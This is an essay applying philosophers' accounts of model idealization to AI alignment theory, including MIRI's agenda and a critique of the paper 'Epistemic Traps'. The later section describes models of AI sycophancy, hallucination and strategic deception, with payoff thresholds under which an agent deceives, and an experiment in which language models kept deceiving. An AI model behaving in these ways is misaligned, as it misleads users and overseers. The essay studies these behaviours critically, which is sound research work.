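# Galilean, minimalist and multiple-models idealization in AI alignment theory

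## What idealization is, and three reasons for doing it

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to pursue the goals their designers or users intend. Alignment theory studies this problem with definitions, proofs and thought experiments rather than trained systems. Theorists ask, for instance, whether a capable agent would let people switch it off, or how a person could supervise a system that knows far more than she does.

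Much of AI alignment theory concerns systems that nobody has built. Researchers want to know how a machine that plans better than its overseers would behave before anyone runs one, partly because some of the failures they worry about would be hard to reverse. They cannot measure a machine that does not exist, so they reason about mathematical models instead. These models are often unrealistic. Some describe a machine with unlimited computing power, and some describe a world with only three possible events. Whether conclusions about the models apply to real machines depends a good deal on why the theorist made them unrealistic. Philosophers of science have long asked the same question about models in physics, chemistry and economics.

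A target system is the thing a modeller wants to learn about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* defines it as the selected part or aspect of the world that a model represents. For example, the atom is the target of Bohr's atomic model, and a population of predators and prey is the target of the Lotka–Volterra equations. In alignment theory, the target may not exist yet, in which case nobody can compare the model with it.

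Idealization is the deliberate introduction of a distortion into a model. Mistakes don't count, and on the usual view neither do omissions, which philosophers call abstraction. An astronomer who treats the planets as perfect spheres is idealizing, but one who leaves out their colour is only abstracting, because she has said nothing false about them. The encyclopedia also reports a proposal by the philosopher John Norton that distinguishes idealization from approximation. On his proposal, someone who gives the period of a wall pendulum as "roughly two seconds" is approximating, because the description is inexact but still about the real pendulum. Someone who calculates with a massless string and a bob of no size is idealizing, since they are now studying a fictitious pendulum. Alignment theorists mostly idealize in this sense rather than approximate.

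De-idealization means removing a distortion, or showing how much it changes the result. The standard illustration is Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, which *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua 2026) takes from earlier literature. Bohr treated the nucleus as infinitely heavy and ignored relativity. Using the true mass of the nucleus shifts the energy levels by about one part in 1,800, so a physicist who needs only three significant figures can keep treating the nucleus as infinitely heavy and know how large the error is. Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity to the model a few years later. His version yielded small splittings in the hydrogen spectrum that Bohr's had missed, and it reduced to Bohr's when the electron moved much more slowly than light. Sommerfeld still treated the proton as having no parts. In practice, de-idealization nearly always deals with one distortion at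 a time.

Deidealization can also be harder than the word suggests. Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, studied how economists try to make their models more realistic, and they doubt that a modeller can simply reverse the simplifying steps. The factors she left out may depend on one another and on the factors she kept. If they do, adding them changes the rest of the model, and she ends up rebuilding it.

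### Three reasons for distorting a model

Philosophers have given many accounts of what justifies this distortion. In *Three Kinds of Idealization*, Weisberg (2007) saw little convergence in thirty years of that literature and proposed that modellers use one name for three different activities: Galilean, minimalist and multiple-models idealization, each with its own justification. A later review, *Idealization* (Elliott-Graves and Weisberg 2014), kept the same division.

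In Galilean idealization, a modeller distorts a problem that is too hard to solve into an easier one, intending to remove the distortion later. The name and the classic defence come from McMullin's *Galilean Idealization* (1985), and refer to Galileo's habit of studying motion as if friction and air did not exist. Weisberg's example is the calculation of molecular wavefunctions, the mathematical objects from which chemists can work out a molecule's energy and shape. A wavefunction obeys the Schrödinger equation, which nobody can solve exactly for a molecule with several electrons, because every electron repels every other. In one common method, chemists pretend that each electron moves in the averaged field of all the rest. They then partly correct for the averaging by letting electrons avoid each other in pairs, then in threes, and so on as far as computing power allows. Faster computers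 have produced better wavefunctions for bigger molecules, and the exact solution remains the goal.

The justification for Galilean idealization is purely practical, since the chemist would have no answer at all without the distortion. The distortion should therefore be temporary, and when methods improve, the chemist no longer has a reason to keep it. Knuuttila and Morgan note that the philosopher Robert Batterman found this somewhat paradoxical, because the prospect of removing the distortion later justifies it today. This means we can ask how much progress has been made toward removing it.

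In minimalist idealization, the modeller keeps only the causal factors that make a difference to the phenomenon and does not plan to restore the others. A factor is a difference-maker if the model no longer yields the phenomenon without it. The idea owes most to the philosopher Michael Strevens. His favourite case is Boyle's law, according to which the pressure of a thin gas at fixed temperature is inversely proportional to its volume.

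A textbook derivation of Boyle's law assumes that gas molecules never hit one another. A box of length L and volume V holds N molecules of mass m. A molecule moving towards the end wall at speed v bounces off and delivers momentum 2mv. It returns after a time 2L/v, so its average push on the wall is mv²/L. Adding up the pushes of all the molecules and dividing by the area of the wall gives the pressure P = Nm⟨v²⟩/V, where ⟨v²⟩ is the average of v² over the molecules. That average is constant at a fixed temperature, so P times V is constant, as Boyle's law states.

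The assumption that gas molecules don't collide is far from true. In ordinary air, a molecule travels less than a thousandth of a millimetre between collisions, so almost none crosses a box without hitting another. Boyle's law still holds because collisions pass momentum between molecules without changing, on average, how much of it reaches the wall. In *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization*, Strevens concludes that leaving collisions out shortens the algebra and also indicates that they contribute nothing to the explanation of the law. Putting them back would lengthen the derivation without improving our understanding of why the law holds, so a minimalist idealization can be kept permanently.

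Doyle, Egan and colleagues, in *Non-Factive Understanding*, agree that at low density and high temperature the interactions between molecules make no difference to the gas law. But they point out that a gas whose molecules never interacted could not settle into equilibrium, and without equilibrium its pressure and temperature would not be well defined. A factor is therefore irrelevant only relative to a particular phenomenon. The explanation of the gas law can leave out molecular interactions, even though they are part of why the law has anything to apply to.

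An economic example makes the same point and is closer to alignment theory because it features perfectly rational agents. In *Explanation, Idealisation and the Goldilocks Problem*, Weatherson asks why four competing petrol stations on one corner charge the same price. The usual explanation assumes that drivers learn every price for free, that they always maximize utility and that the petrol is identical. None of this is quite true. Following Strevens, Weatherson reads the first assumption as saying that the cost of price information falls within a range near zero, and how wide that range can be depends on the question. The small cost of finding out the prices hardly matters when explaining why they match, but it fully explains why the stations put up such enormous price signs.

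So the minimalist claims more than the Galilean does. A Galilean idealizer says that she cannot yet do better, while a minimalist says that the omitted factors do not matter, which is a claim about the world and may be wrong. (Batterman defends another kind of minimal model, which is supposed to explain without isolating any causes. Weisberg's category is mainly about the causal kind.)

Multiple-models idealization is the deliberate use of several models with incompatible assumptions because no single model meets every aim. Weisberg's example is the United States National Weather Service, which runs several models of global atmospheric circulation. The models simplify the physical processes that produce weather in different ways, so they cannot all be right. Forecasters keep them all because they forecast better with the whole set than with any one model. In other fields the aims themselves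 conflict. The ecologist Richard Levins argued in the 1960s that models of populations trade off generality, realism and precision against one another.

A multiple-models idealizer uses several incompatible models and doesn't expect one to replace the rest. Two research groups with rival theories of a disease also hold incompatible models, but each group expects one theory to replace the other. The idealizer may improve or drop individual models, but keeps a collection as long as no single model can serve every purpose. Weather forecasting is a disputable example, since Walmsley argues in *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization* that Weisberg's category misdescribes how scientists use such ensembles of models.

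### One model of a chemical bond, two reasons for using it

Weisberg gives an example showing that one can't tell the kinds of idealization apart by looking at the mathematics.

In a molecule of two atoms, such as hydrogen chloride, the atoms vibrate around a preferred distance r₀. A standard model treats the bond as a spring, or harmonic oscillator, so the energy needed to stretch or squeeze it to a length r is ½k(r − r₀)², where k is the stiffness. The frequency of vibration is proportional to the square root of k/μ, where μ (the reduced mass) is the product of the two atoms' masses divided by their sum. In quantum mechanics, the molecule can have only certain vibrational energies, and for a perfect spring these are evenly spaced.

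A real bond does not behave exactly like a spring. It breaks if the atoms are pulled far enough apart, whereas the energy in the spring formula keeps rising. Its energy levels also get closer together as the energy increases, while the formula spaces them evenly. Hydrogen chloride absorbs light at about 2,886 cm⁻¹ when it moves up one level from the lowest. The formula therefore predicts 5,772 cm⁻¹ for two levels and 8,658 cm⁻¹ for three, but the measured values are about 5,668 and 8,347 cm⁻¹.

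Now suppose that two chemists use this model. The first wants the molecule's energies. Ideally she would compute the energy for every arrangement of its atoms, but in a large molecule the energy depends on too many variables for this to be practical. Near its lowest point, though, any smooth energy curve looks like a parabola, and the spring formula is that parabola. She knows she can improve it by adding a term in (r − r₀)³, then one in (r − r₀)⁴, and so on up to the full curve. She is a Galilean idealizer because she regards the gap between 5,772 and 5,668 as an error, which she will correct when she has enough computing power.

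The second chemist, a minimalist idealizer, wants to know why a bond has a characteristic frequency and why that frequency falls when a heavier isotope replaces one of the atoms. He answers that stiffness and mass are what matter. If deuterium, which is about twice as heavy, replaces ordinary hydrogen and the stiffness k stays the same, the spring formula gives a drop from 2,886 to about 2,070. The measured value is about 2,091. He could reduce the remaining one per cent error by including the extra terms, but he sees no reason to, because they would add nothing to his explanation of why heavier atoms vibrate more slowly.

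Both chemists write the same equation and get the same numbers from it, but they differ in what they would do with a faster computer and in what would prove them wrong. If the higher terms turned out to govern the isotope effect, the second chemist's main claim would be false, while the first would only have learnt which correction to make next. Whether a minimalist defence is possible also depends on the phenomenon. Nobody can give one for the spring as an explanation of how bonds break, because the spring leaves out the feature that lets them break.

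The kind of idealization therefore depends on the modeller's reason for making it, and cannot be identified from the equations alone. A single model may contain several kinds if the modeller has different reasons for different distortions. For example, a theorist who models an agent with unlimited computing power may want to replace it with a bounded agent once someone works out the mathematics, or she may think that the bounds make no difference to the behaviour she is explaining. She would define the agent the same way in either case.

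### The standards behind the reasons

Weisberg traces the three kinds to what he calls representational ideals, the standards by which a modeller judges a model. An ideal specifies what the model should include, and how closely and in which respects it should match its target.

The most demanding ideal is completeness, which requires a model to include every property of the target and every external factor that affects it, all represented as precisely as possible. No model has met this standard. Weisberg thinks it can still guide research, because it lets a modeller rank imperfect models and gives her a direction in which to improve them. Luo and Chua object to any account on which a model is justified only through a return to the full representation. On such an account, physicists in the 1920s were not justified in using Bohr's model, because they knew nothing about the inside of the proton.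 The objection seems correct, but it only shows that a model need not be complete before it can be used. Modellers can still aim for completeness, and a Galilean idealizer can remove her idealizations step by step, as Sommerfeld did with Bohr's model.

A modeller who follows the ideal of simplicity includes as little as she can while the model still behaves roughly like the target. This suits teaching and building intuition. The ideal of primary causes is stricter, because the model must include the main factors that actually produce the phenomenon, even those that simplicity would let her omit because the behaviour looks right without them.

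Maximal output accuracy concerns predictions alone, so a formula fitted to past data can do perfectly well by this standard even if it describes no mechanism. Generality over possible cases instead favours models that cover many possible systems, whether or not those systems exist. This appeals to alignment theorists because a theorem about every agent of a certain type also covers agents that nobody has built yet, although it may provide very little information about any one of them.

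The modeller's ideal is a complete representation in Galilean idealization, and a model that includes only the primary causes in minimalist idealization. Multiple-models idealization has no single ideal. A modeller who wants accurate output, generality and simplicity often cannot get all three from one model, so she may build a separate model for each.

| Kind | Reason for the distortion | Expected lifetime | Ideal | Example |
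| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Galilean | The undistorted problem is too hard to solve | Until methods improve | Completeness | Approximate molecular wavefunctions |
| Minimalist | The omitted factors make no difference to the phenomenon | Permanent | Primary causes only | Boyle's law without collisions |
| Multiple-models | No single model meets every aim | As long as that remains so | Several, divided among the models | A weather service's circulation models |

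## How to tell which purpose a research program claims

Alignment researchers rarely say which kind of idealization they are using. A reader can't tell from the equations either, because two chemists can use the same oscillator model for different reasons. The reader therefore has to look at what the researchers write about their model, which takes five steps.

1. List the distortions. Write down every assumption that is false of the target system, and keep them separate, because the authors may have a different reason for each. "The agent has unlimited computing power" belongs on the list. A mere omission does not, unless the mathematics requires the factor to be absent.
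2. Find the sentences in which the authors say what the result is for, usually in the abstract, the introduction or the conclusion. An author who writes "explains" has claimed more than one who writes "is a first step towards". Note the date too, because purposes change.
3. Ask whether the authors would drop the model if they could compute the full problem. If they would, the idealization is Galilean. A list of assumptions to relax in future work is good evidence of this.
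4. Ask whether they say that the omitted factors do not matter. A minimalist has to say so or imply it, for example by claiming that a result holds for any sufficiently capable agent. An author who sets a factor aside has not yet claimed that it makes no difference.
5. Ask whether they keep rival models on purpose. Mentioning a rival is not enough. They should be able to say what each model is good for and why one model could not do both jobs.

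When the answers conflict, the first step is to check whether they concern the same distortion. An author can consistently treat unlimited computing power as temporary and a two-player setting as harmless. If she gives two reasons for one distortion, the strongest conclusion she draws from the model determines which purpose she claims. For example, she might call an assumption a simplification but conclude that all capable agents will resist being switched off. That conclusion is safe only if the assumption makes no difference, so she has to defend the assumption as a minimalist would, even if she didn't intend to.

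When the answers are missing, a reader can apply the same rule by working out which purpose the conclusion would need and recording it as implied rather than stated. If a paper draws no conclusion about real systems, "unclear" is an acceptable answer. Some models serve purposes outside the three kinds, such as describing a worst case.

### Four arguments for one agenda

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, developed an agenda called highly reliable agent designs. Its researchers try to work out in general mathematical terms how an agent should reason and choose. Their topics include decision theory and logical uncertainty, which concerns how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims one has not had time to prove or refute.

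The agenda's proponents name the distortions themselves. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, quote Rob Bensinger of MIRI on two of them. Traditional models assume that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, and that an agent and its environment affect each other only through simple, well-defined channels. Bensinger describes the agenda as an attempt to do without such assumptions. Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, similarly said that the field inherited perfect rationality from earlier decision theory and is trying to make it more realistic. On the third question, these accounts favour a Galilean reading, because MIRI's researchers did not introduce most of these distortions and removing them is much of the work.

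The purpose of the results is harder to identify. Rice and Manheim reviewed published and informal writing, consulted experts and found four arguments for the agenda. They add that its proponents have sometimes used more than one argument, or left it unclear which they meant.

The most modest argument, incidental utility, is that the research teaches people something useful about AI safety, whether or not other research would teach them more. Wei Dai, for example, has argued that studying decision theory helps people understand how AI systems with flawed decision procedures might fail.

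The other three arguments are much more ambitious. Their proponents hold that this is the most important kind of safety research, and that nobody can align a smarter-than-human system without it. The deconfusion argument is that researchers are still too confused about basic notions such as agency to have much hope of aligning advanced AI. Its proponents compare this to planning a trip to the Moon before anyone has invented calculus. They don't think a finished theory is necessary, because being much less confused might be enough.

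Precise specification is a more demanding purpose, since it requires a theory of rationality exact enough for engineers to build an agent from the ground up and know how it reasons. Demski expects people to be able to do this eventually, though Rice and Manheim note that he does not necessarily claim to be working towards it.

Prediction is the most demanding of the four. Its goal is a theory that people could use to predict roughly what any agent will do, even one whose inner workings nobody understands. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who argues for this goal, although some critics seem to attribute it to MIRI. They found one supporter outside MIRI, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth.

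Rice and Manheim use logical quantifiers to distinguish the last two arguments. Let P(x) mean that people can understand agent x and predict its behaviour well enough to be satisfied. Precise specification needs a theory that makes P(x) true of at least one advanced agent (∃x P(x)), while prediction needs a theory that makes it true of every agent (∀x P(x)). A single neural network that the theory cannot handle would refute the second claim but not the first. The first claim is easier to defend, but it is less useful if other people build the most capable systems by methods that the theory does not cover.

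### Which kind of idealization each argument implies

Rice and Manheim do not discuss kinds of idealization, so matching their arguments to Weisberg's categories is a matter of interpretation.

Precise specification implies Galilean idealization. Nobody can run an agent that needs unlimited computing power, so engineers must remove that distortion before they have a machine. Unlike astronomers, they can also change the target to suit the model. For instance, they could try to design a machine whose inputs and outputs actually pass through a few well-defined channels.

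If a research program aims to predict how agents behave, that implies minimalist idealization. Agents differ in their architecture, training and hardware, and a theory of all of them has to leave out most of these details. Its predictions will be right only if the omitted details make little difference. Wentworth compares such a theory to statistical mechanics. He notes that physicists could in principle calculate everything from quantum mechanics, but in practice they can predict little of interest without statistical mechanics.

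A research program that aims at deconfusion could idealize for different purposes. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI wrote in 2016 that the techniques people can use in a safe AI will probably have very simple cores, and that the complicated parts of a solution will not carry over to real systems. This is close to minimalism, whereas Bensinger's wish to remove simplifying assumptions is Galilean. A researcher might also become less confused by working with a model and later discarding it, without correcting its distortions or showing that they are harmless.

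A research program can claim that its models are incidentally useful without committing to any of the three kinds of idealization. To be useful in this way, a model of a flawed decision procedure only has to suggest a failure to look for in a real system.

None of the four arguments implies multiple-models idealization. Rice and Manheim report wide agreement that AI safety needs a portfolio of approaches, but the reason to hold a portfolio is that some of the approaches may fail. A multiple-models idealizer would need all her models even if every one of them worked.

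Sorting the arguments this way makes the objections easier to judge. Daniel Dewey, a program officer at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, objected in 2017 that AIXI and Solomonoff induction did not seem to have been applicable to real AI systems. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, and Solomonoff induction is the ideal method of prediction that it uses. For a Galilean idealizer, this is a complaint about slow progress, which she can answer by making progress. The objection is more serious for a minimalist, because the same evidence suggests that she may have kept the wrong factors.

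Another objection comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who expects the details of good reasoning to be messy. Rice and Manheim list this as an objection to precise specification, but it seems to be a stronger objection to prediction. A builder might add the messy details one at a time or choose a tidier design, while a theory of every agent has to leave them out.

MIRI's researchers mostly described a Galilean project. Some of them also expressed minimalist hopes about simple cores, and those hopes need a separate defence.

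### Is rationality more like momentum or fitness?

Whether anyone could provide that defence depends on what kind of theory of rationality is possible. In a 2018 essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo used the name "realism about rationality" for a mindset in which intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. He was sceptical of it. In the long argument that followed, the participants disagreed even about what the dispute was, which is why the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality* has "something like" in its title.

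Momentum is mass times velocity, so a physicist who knows these two quantities can calculate it without knowing what the object is made of or how it got there. But Ngo pointed out that biologists can't write a simple equation for an organism's fitness, roughly its expected success in leaving descendants, in terms of more basic traits. They would need to describe the organism's whole body, its genes and its surroundings.

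The minimalist reading of MIRI's agenda holds only if rationality is like momentum. If rationality is like fitness as Ngo described it, the details that a minimalist wants to ignore determine the outcome.

Demski replied that he thought rationality was closer to fitness, but that this mattered less than Ngo supposed. Biologists cannot write down the fitness function of a particular animal, but they still need the theory of evolution to explain why animals are built as they are. Demski wanted a similar theory for agents. He also expected a theory for predicting what agents do to be much more approximate than one for building them, because nobody can be sure what a learning system will learn when the problem is complex.

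Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought it mattered a great deal whether a theory of rationality could be precise enough for people to build further theories on top of it. A programmer who writes "x + y" can rely on the computer to add correctly without thinking about its circuits. Because such abstractions hardly ever fail, engineers can stack many of them to build a search engine. A less precise theory supports only conclusions that are close to it, as when doctors infer from evolution that overusing antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria. Shah saw at least two steps between MIRI's theories and advanced AI, because the theories would have to change how people do machine learning and machine learning would then have to produce the AI. He doubted, with weak confidence, that MIRI's theories would ever be precise enough for that. Rice and Manheim use this idea to define a precise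 theory as one that scales to two or more levels of abstraction or indirection, and an imprecise theory as one that scales to at most one.

Demski answered that people who work on computer security instead gain confidence from arguments that rest on few assumptions, each very likely to be true, and that they often don't need an exact model of the attacker. Shah replied that those assumptions have to be about the system people actually build. That seems right, which is a problem for any theorist whose assumptions describe an ideal agent and who cannot yet say how real agents differ from it.

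Population geneticists assume that generations do not overlap and that animals mate at random. Neither is true of most animals, but the resulting equations are exact, and biologists can apply them once they have estimated fitness by other means. A theory of agents might similarly explain general patterns in how agents behave, though predicting a particular agent would require measuring a good deal about it first. This would be a minimalist theory of the patterns, but it would provide much less predictive power than the prediction argument requires.

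Ngo later refined his objection, and the new version also applies to the Galilean reading. He argued that some concepts stop making sense when extended far enough, and that "perfect rationality" may be as empty as "perfect fitness". A Galilean idealizer who starts from a perfectly rational agent and works towards realistic ones needs that starting point to be coherent. Demski partly agreed, but thought the objection didn't apply to much of MIRI's work. He cited logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical claims, because it deals with reasoners that have limited computing resources. Ngo has since come to endorse something very close to the realism he had criticised.

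### A worked example: *Epistemic Traps*

The procedure is easier to apply to a single paper. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain why language models flatter users, state falsehoods confidently and deceive people even after training meant to prevent these behaviors. It argues that a model can behave this way by acting rationally on a picture of the world that is too simple to be accurate.

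The mathematics comes from the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo. In their model, an agent can consider only a limited set of theories about its environment, all of which may be false. It adopts the theory that best fits the data it has seen, then takes the best action according to that theory. But its actions determine what data it sees next, so a behaviour can persist if it generates data that seem to justify it.

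In the model of sycophancy, a user states something false and the agent either agrees or corrects him. The user rewards agreement with probability p_S and correction with probability p_H. The agent does not know these probabilities and cannot represent them separately. It has a single number θ, and it takes the chance of reward to be θ for agreeing and 1 − θ for correcting. If it agrees a fraction π of the time, the value of θ that best fits its experience is

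θ = π p_S + (1 − π)(1 − p_H).

The agent prefers to agree when θ is above one half.

Suppose that users reward correction 90 per cent of the time and agreement 60 per cent. An agent that knew this would always correct them. But an agent that always agrees will settle on θ = 0.6, infer that correction would earn a reward only 40 per cent of the time, and keep agreeing. By the formula, the tipping point is π = 0.8. An agent that agrees more often than that gets stuck in sycophancy, while one that agrees less often moves towards honesty. If both rewards are rare, the agent switches back and forth, because each behaviour makes the other look better. It is certain to end up honest only if p_H is above one half and p_S is below it. Xu and colleagues reuse the same equations for hallucination, with fluent falsehoods in place of agreement.

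A second model covers strategic deception. Honesty earns 10 points, successful deception earns 100, and getting caught loses 100, so deception has a higher expected score than honesty only if the chance of getting caught is below 45 per cent. The agent's estimate of that chance always stays within a fixed range. The agent will always deceive if the whole range lies below 45 per cent, however often it gets caught, and will never deceive if the whole range lies above 45 per cent.

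The first step of the procedure gives the following list.

| Distortion | Reason that Xu and colleagues give | What they varied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent has only two actions | Simplicity, in the sycophancy model | Nothing |
| One number represents everything the agent believes about rewards | It is simple and representative of many kinds of error | They compared it with an agent that knows the true rewards |
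| The environment never changes | None | The reward probabilities and the risk of detection between runs, but not within one |
| The agent learns from unlimited experience and always takes the action that looks best to it | The economic theory requires it | They tested language models over 50 steps, with a memory of the last ten |
| The estimate of risk stays within a fixed range | It represents the agent's built-in assumptions | Three ranges |

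Xu and colleagues have a minimalist purpose. They want to explain why these failures, which their abstract calls "structural necessities", persist and to predict when they will appear. They treat the one-number belief as a standard form for many failures in which an agent pursues a proxy for its real objective, which implies that the missing detail does not matter. They do not present it as an approximation that they will replace when they can compute something better. Nor do they deliberately keep a rival model, since they reject the standard one, in which agents know the true rewards, as insufficient. The exception is the assumption that there are only two actions, which they introduce "for simplicity". That assumption needs a minimalist defence too, because a claim about what real language models must do cannot depend on there being only two possible replies.

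Their evidence does not yet provide one. The boundary for guaranteed honesty is one half because the agent assumes that its two chances of reward add up to one. If it assumed that they added up to 1.2, the boundary would be 0.6. The comparison with a fully informed agent also changes two things at once, since that agent can represent the two rewards separately and already knows what they are. A different agent might be able to represent them separately but have to learn them. If it always agreed, it would never find out what correction would earn, and it might go on believing that correction is rarely rewarded. Its sycophancy could then persist even though, by Xu and colleagues' own definitions, nothing is wrong with its set of theories. The failure can therefore occur without the false picture of the world that is supposed to be its main cause.

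Xu and colleagues also ran experiments on six language models, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek. For sycophancy, they tried 100 combinations of reward probabilities and showed each model its recent actions and rewards, without retraining it. The models were mostly honest where the theory predicted honesty, and they switched most often when both rewards were rare. This pattern held across all six models and is evidence for the theory. But a much cruder rule, which repeats an action after a reward and changes it after a failure, would also produce frequent switching when rewards are rare, and they did not test their theory against it.

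The deception experiment is weaker. Its overconfident agents were language models instructed to put the risk at under ten per cent and to rarely update this belief, even after failures. They kept deceiving almost all the time, even when detection was nearly certain. This shows that the models followed the instruction, but not that ordinary training gives a language model beliefs it cannot revise.

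*Epistemic Traps* proves that a simple learner with a false model of the world can remain sycophantic even when honesty brings more reward. This mechanism is possible and worth looking for in real systems, but calling it a necessity is a much stronger claim.

### Signs that the purpose has shifted

Xu and colleagues introduce an assumption for simplicity and later draw a conclusion that holds only if the assumption is harmless. Changes like this are easy to miss because each sentence looks reasonable on its own.

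In the most familiar case, a critic objects that a model is unrealistic, and the modelers reply that it is only a first step. A few years later they, or people who cite them, use the same model to explain why real systems behave as they do, although nobody has removed the distortion or shown that it makes no difference. A reader can catch this shift by comparing the dated sentences from the second step of the procedure.

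Another sign is a change in scope, as when someone proves that an agent of a certain kind could behave badly but writes in the summary that advanced agents will. In Rice and Manheim's terms, this replaces ∃ with ∀. Critics can make the same change when they describe an author's claim. If Dewey was criticising the prediction argument, as Rice and Manheim think possible, he was judging MIRI's work by a purpose that none of its researchers seem to have claimed.

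If the same assumption appears in the list of future work in paper after paper and nobody tries to relax it, researchers are in practice treating it as permanent. They may be right to, but they should then explain to readers why the assumption does not matter.

A change of purpose can be legitimate. For example, if a physicist leaves molecular collisions out of her derivation of Boyle's law to simplify the algebra, and later calculates that they do not change the result, she has good reason to leave them out permanently.

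## Which robustness test fits which purpose

Robustness analysis means varying a model's assumptions to see which results still hold. For example, a physicist might derive Boyle's law without collisions between gas molecules, then check whether including them would change the result. Robustness analysis is most useful when modellers have little data about the target and no deeper theory for estimating how much error each distortion introduces, as is usually the case in alignment theory.

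Ecologists were in a similar position in the 1960s. Levins (1966) estimated in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* that a faithful model of several interacting species might need a hundred partial differential equations and hundreds of measurements, many of which would each take a lifetime. Computers could not solve the equations, and a solution would have meant nothing to people anyway. Ecologists therefore had to simplify, but then could not be sure whether a result came from the biology or the simplifications.

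Levins proposed attacking the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways but share a biological assumption. If they all lead to similar results, the modeller has what he called a robust theorem, and "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". (*Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality*, an essay on Levins, traces the phrase to old advice for left-wing readers of mainstream newspapers.)

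Levins's example was the claim that species in uncertain environments evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions. One of his models allowed only two kinds of environment, and another allowed a continuous range. Both supported the claim, but both ignored genetics and assumed that populations move towards whatever is best for them. Levins built a third model, with one gene in two variants, and it supported the claim too. He chose it because it dropped an assumption that the first two shared, which made it a better test than another model like them would have been.

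### The Volterra principle in four steps

In *Robustness Analysis*, Weisberg (2005) turned Levins's idea into a four-step procedure: find a result that several models share, find the structure that produces it in each, interpret that structure as a claim about the world, and find out what would defeat the claim. His main example comes from the mathematician Vito Volterra, who wanted to know why predatory fish became more common in the Adriatic during the First World War, when there was less fishing.

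Let V be the number of prey and P the number of predators. In the basic model, which Alfred Lotka developed independently, they change at the rates

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP.

Here r is the rate at which prey multiply when no predators are around, m is the rate at which predators die, a measures how easily predators catch prey, and b converts captured prey into new predators. Both populations rise and fall forever, but over time they average r/a predators and m/(ab) prey, the values at which neither population would change. The average number of predators therefore depends on how fast prey multiply, and the average number of prey depends on how fast predators die. The ratio of these averages is rb/m predators for each prey animal.

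Suppose that r = 0.5, a = 0.1, b = 0.2 and m = 0.3. There are then 5 predators and 15 prey on average (in thousands, say), a ratio of 0.33. A pesticide that harms both species lowers r to 0.4 and raises m to 0.4. The averages become 4 predators and 20 prey, a ratio of 0.20. The pesticide kills prey but leaves more of them, because it also kills the animals that eat them. This is the Volterra principle. Fishing works like the pesticide, so a pause in fishing helps the predators.

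The result might still be an artefact of the model. Without predators, the model's prey would multiply without limit. Ecologists can correct this by replacing rV with rV(1 − V/K), where K is the largest prey population that the environment can support. In the basic model, a predator also catches aV prey per unit of time, however large V becomes. To limit the catch to at most c, ecologists can replace aV with c(1 − e^(−aV/c)). With K = 100 and c = 5, the averages are as follows.

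| Model | Prey, before and after | Predators, before and after | Ratio, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 15, 20 | 5, 4 | 0.33, 0.20 |
| With a limit on prey numbers | 15, 20 | 4.25, 3.2 | 0.28, 0.16 |
| With that limit and predators that get full | 17.8, 25.5 | 4.9, 3.8 | 0.27, 0.15 |

The Volterra principle holds in all three models, but the endless oscillations of the basic model do not appear in all three. When prey numbers have a limit of 100, each swing is only about half as large as the one before, and the populations settle down. The endless oscillations therefore came from assuming unlimited growth. An ecologist who had studied only the basic model could not have known which of the two results to believe.

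The modeller looks for a structure that all three models share and that could produce the result. Weisberg, following the ecologist Joan Roughgarden, says that predator numbers depend mostly on the growth rate of the prey, and prey numbers mostly on the death rate of the predators. In easy cases the common structure is the same piece of mathematics in every model, and the modeller can prove that it produces the result. In harder cases she has to judge whether different pieces of mathematics are similar enough. She then states a conditional that links the structure to the result: other things equal, if the two populations depend on each other in the way Roughgarden describes, a general pesticide will increase the prey and reduce the predators.

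So far the theorem is only about equations. In the third step, the modeller specifies what the symbols stand for in real or possible populations, so that others can check whether a given lake or field has the structure.

The last step is to find out what "other things equal" excludes. For example, suppose that predators also kill one another in fights over territory, which adds a term −dP² to the second equation of the basic model. With d = 0.2, the pesticide reduces the predators from 5 to 4, and it now reduces the prey too, from 65 to 60. The prey decline because a predator's total risk of death, m + dP, falls from 1.3 to 1.2, as the smaller population's reduced fighting saves more predators than the poison kills. The principle reverses in this way whenever d is larger than a. This doesn't refute the theorem, because its "if" part is false when the prey depend mostly on how crowded the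 predators are. But it gives ecologists something definite to look for before they apply the theorem to a particular species.

### Changing the numbers, the structure or the framework

The models in the table above differ in structure, but modellers can also vary other things. Weisberg and Reisman (2008) distinguish three types of robustness in *The Robust Volterra Principle*.

A result is parameter robust if it holds over a range of numerical settings. The ratio rb/m falls whenever r falls and m rises, so in the basic model the Volterra principle does not depend on the particular numbers. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, give the example of Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which members of two groups move around a checkerboard. The groups end up in separate neighbourhoods even if each person wants only a third of their neighbours to be from their own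 group. Changing the size of the board or the population tests whether this result is parameter robust.

A result has structural robustness if it still holds when the modeller adds, removes or replaces an assumption, such as a limit on the number of prey. Representational robustness requires the result to hold in a different kind of model. Weisberg and Reisman wrote computer simulations that follow individual animals instead of population totals and found the Volterra principle there as well.

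These tests can give very different results for the same model. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu and colleagues ran a parameter test by varying the reward probabilities. Only a structural test, such as replacing the agent's single belief about reward with two that it has to learn, could have shown whether the single belief matters.

Structural tests also have a practical limit. Houkes and colleagues distinguish substantial assumptions, which describe the causes at work, from tractability assumptions, which make the mathematics solvable. Critics usually worry most about the tractability assumptions, but these are also the hardest to remove, because without them there may be no result to compare. Simulations can help, since a computer can track a thousand individual animals even if nobody can solve the corresponding equations.

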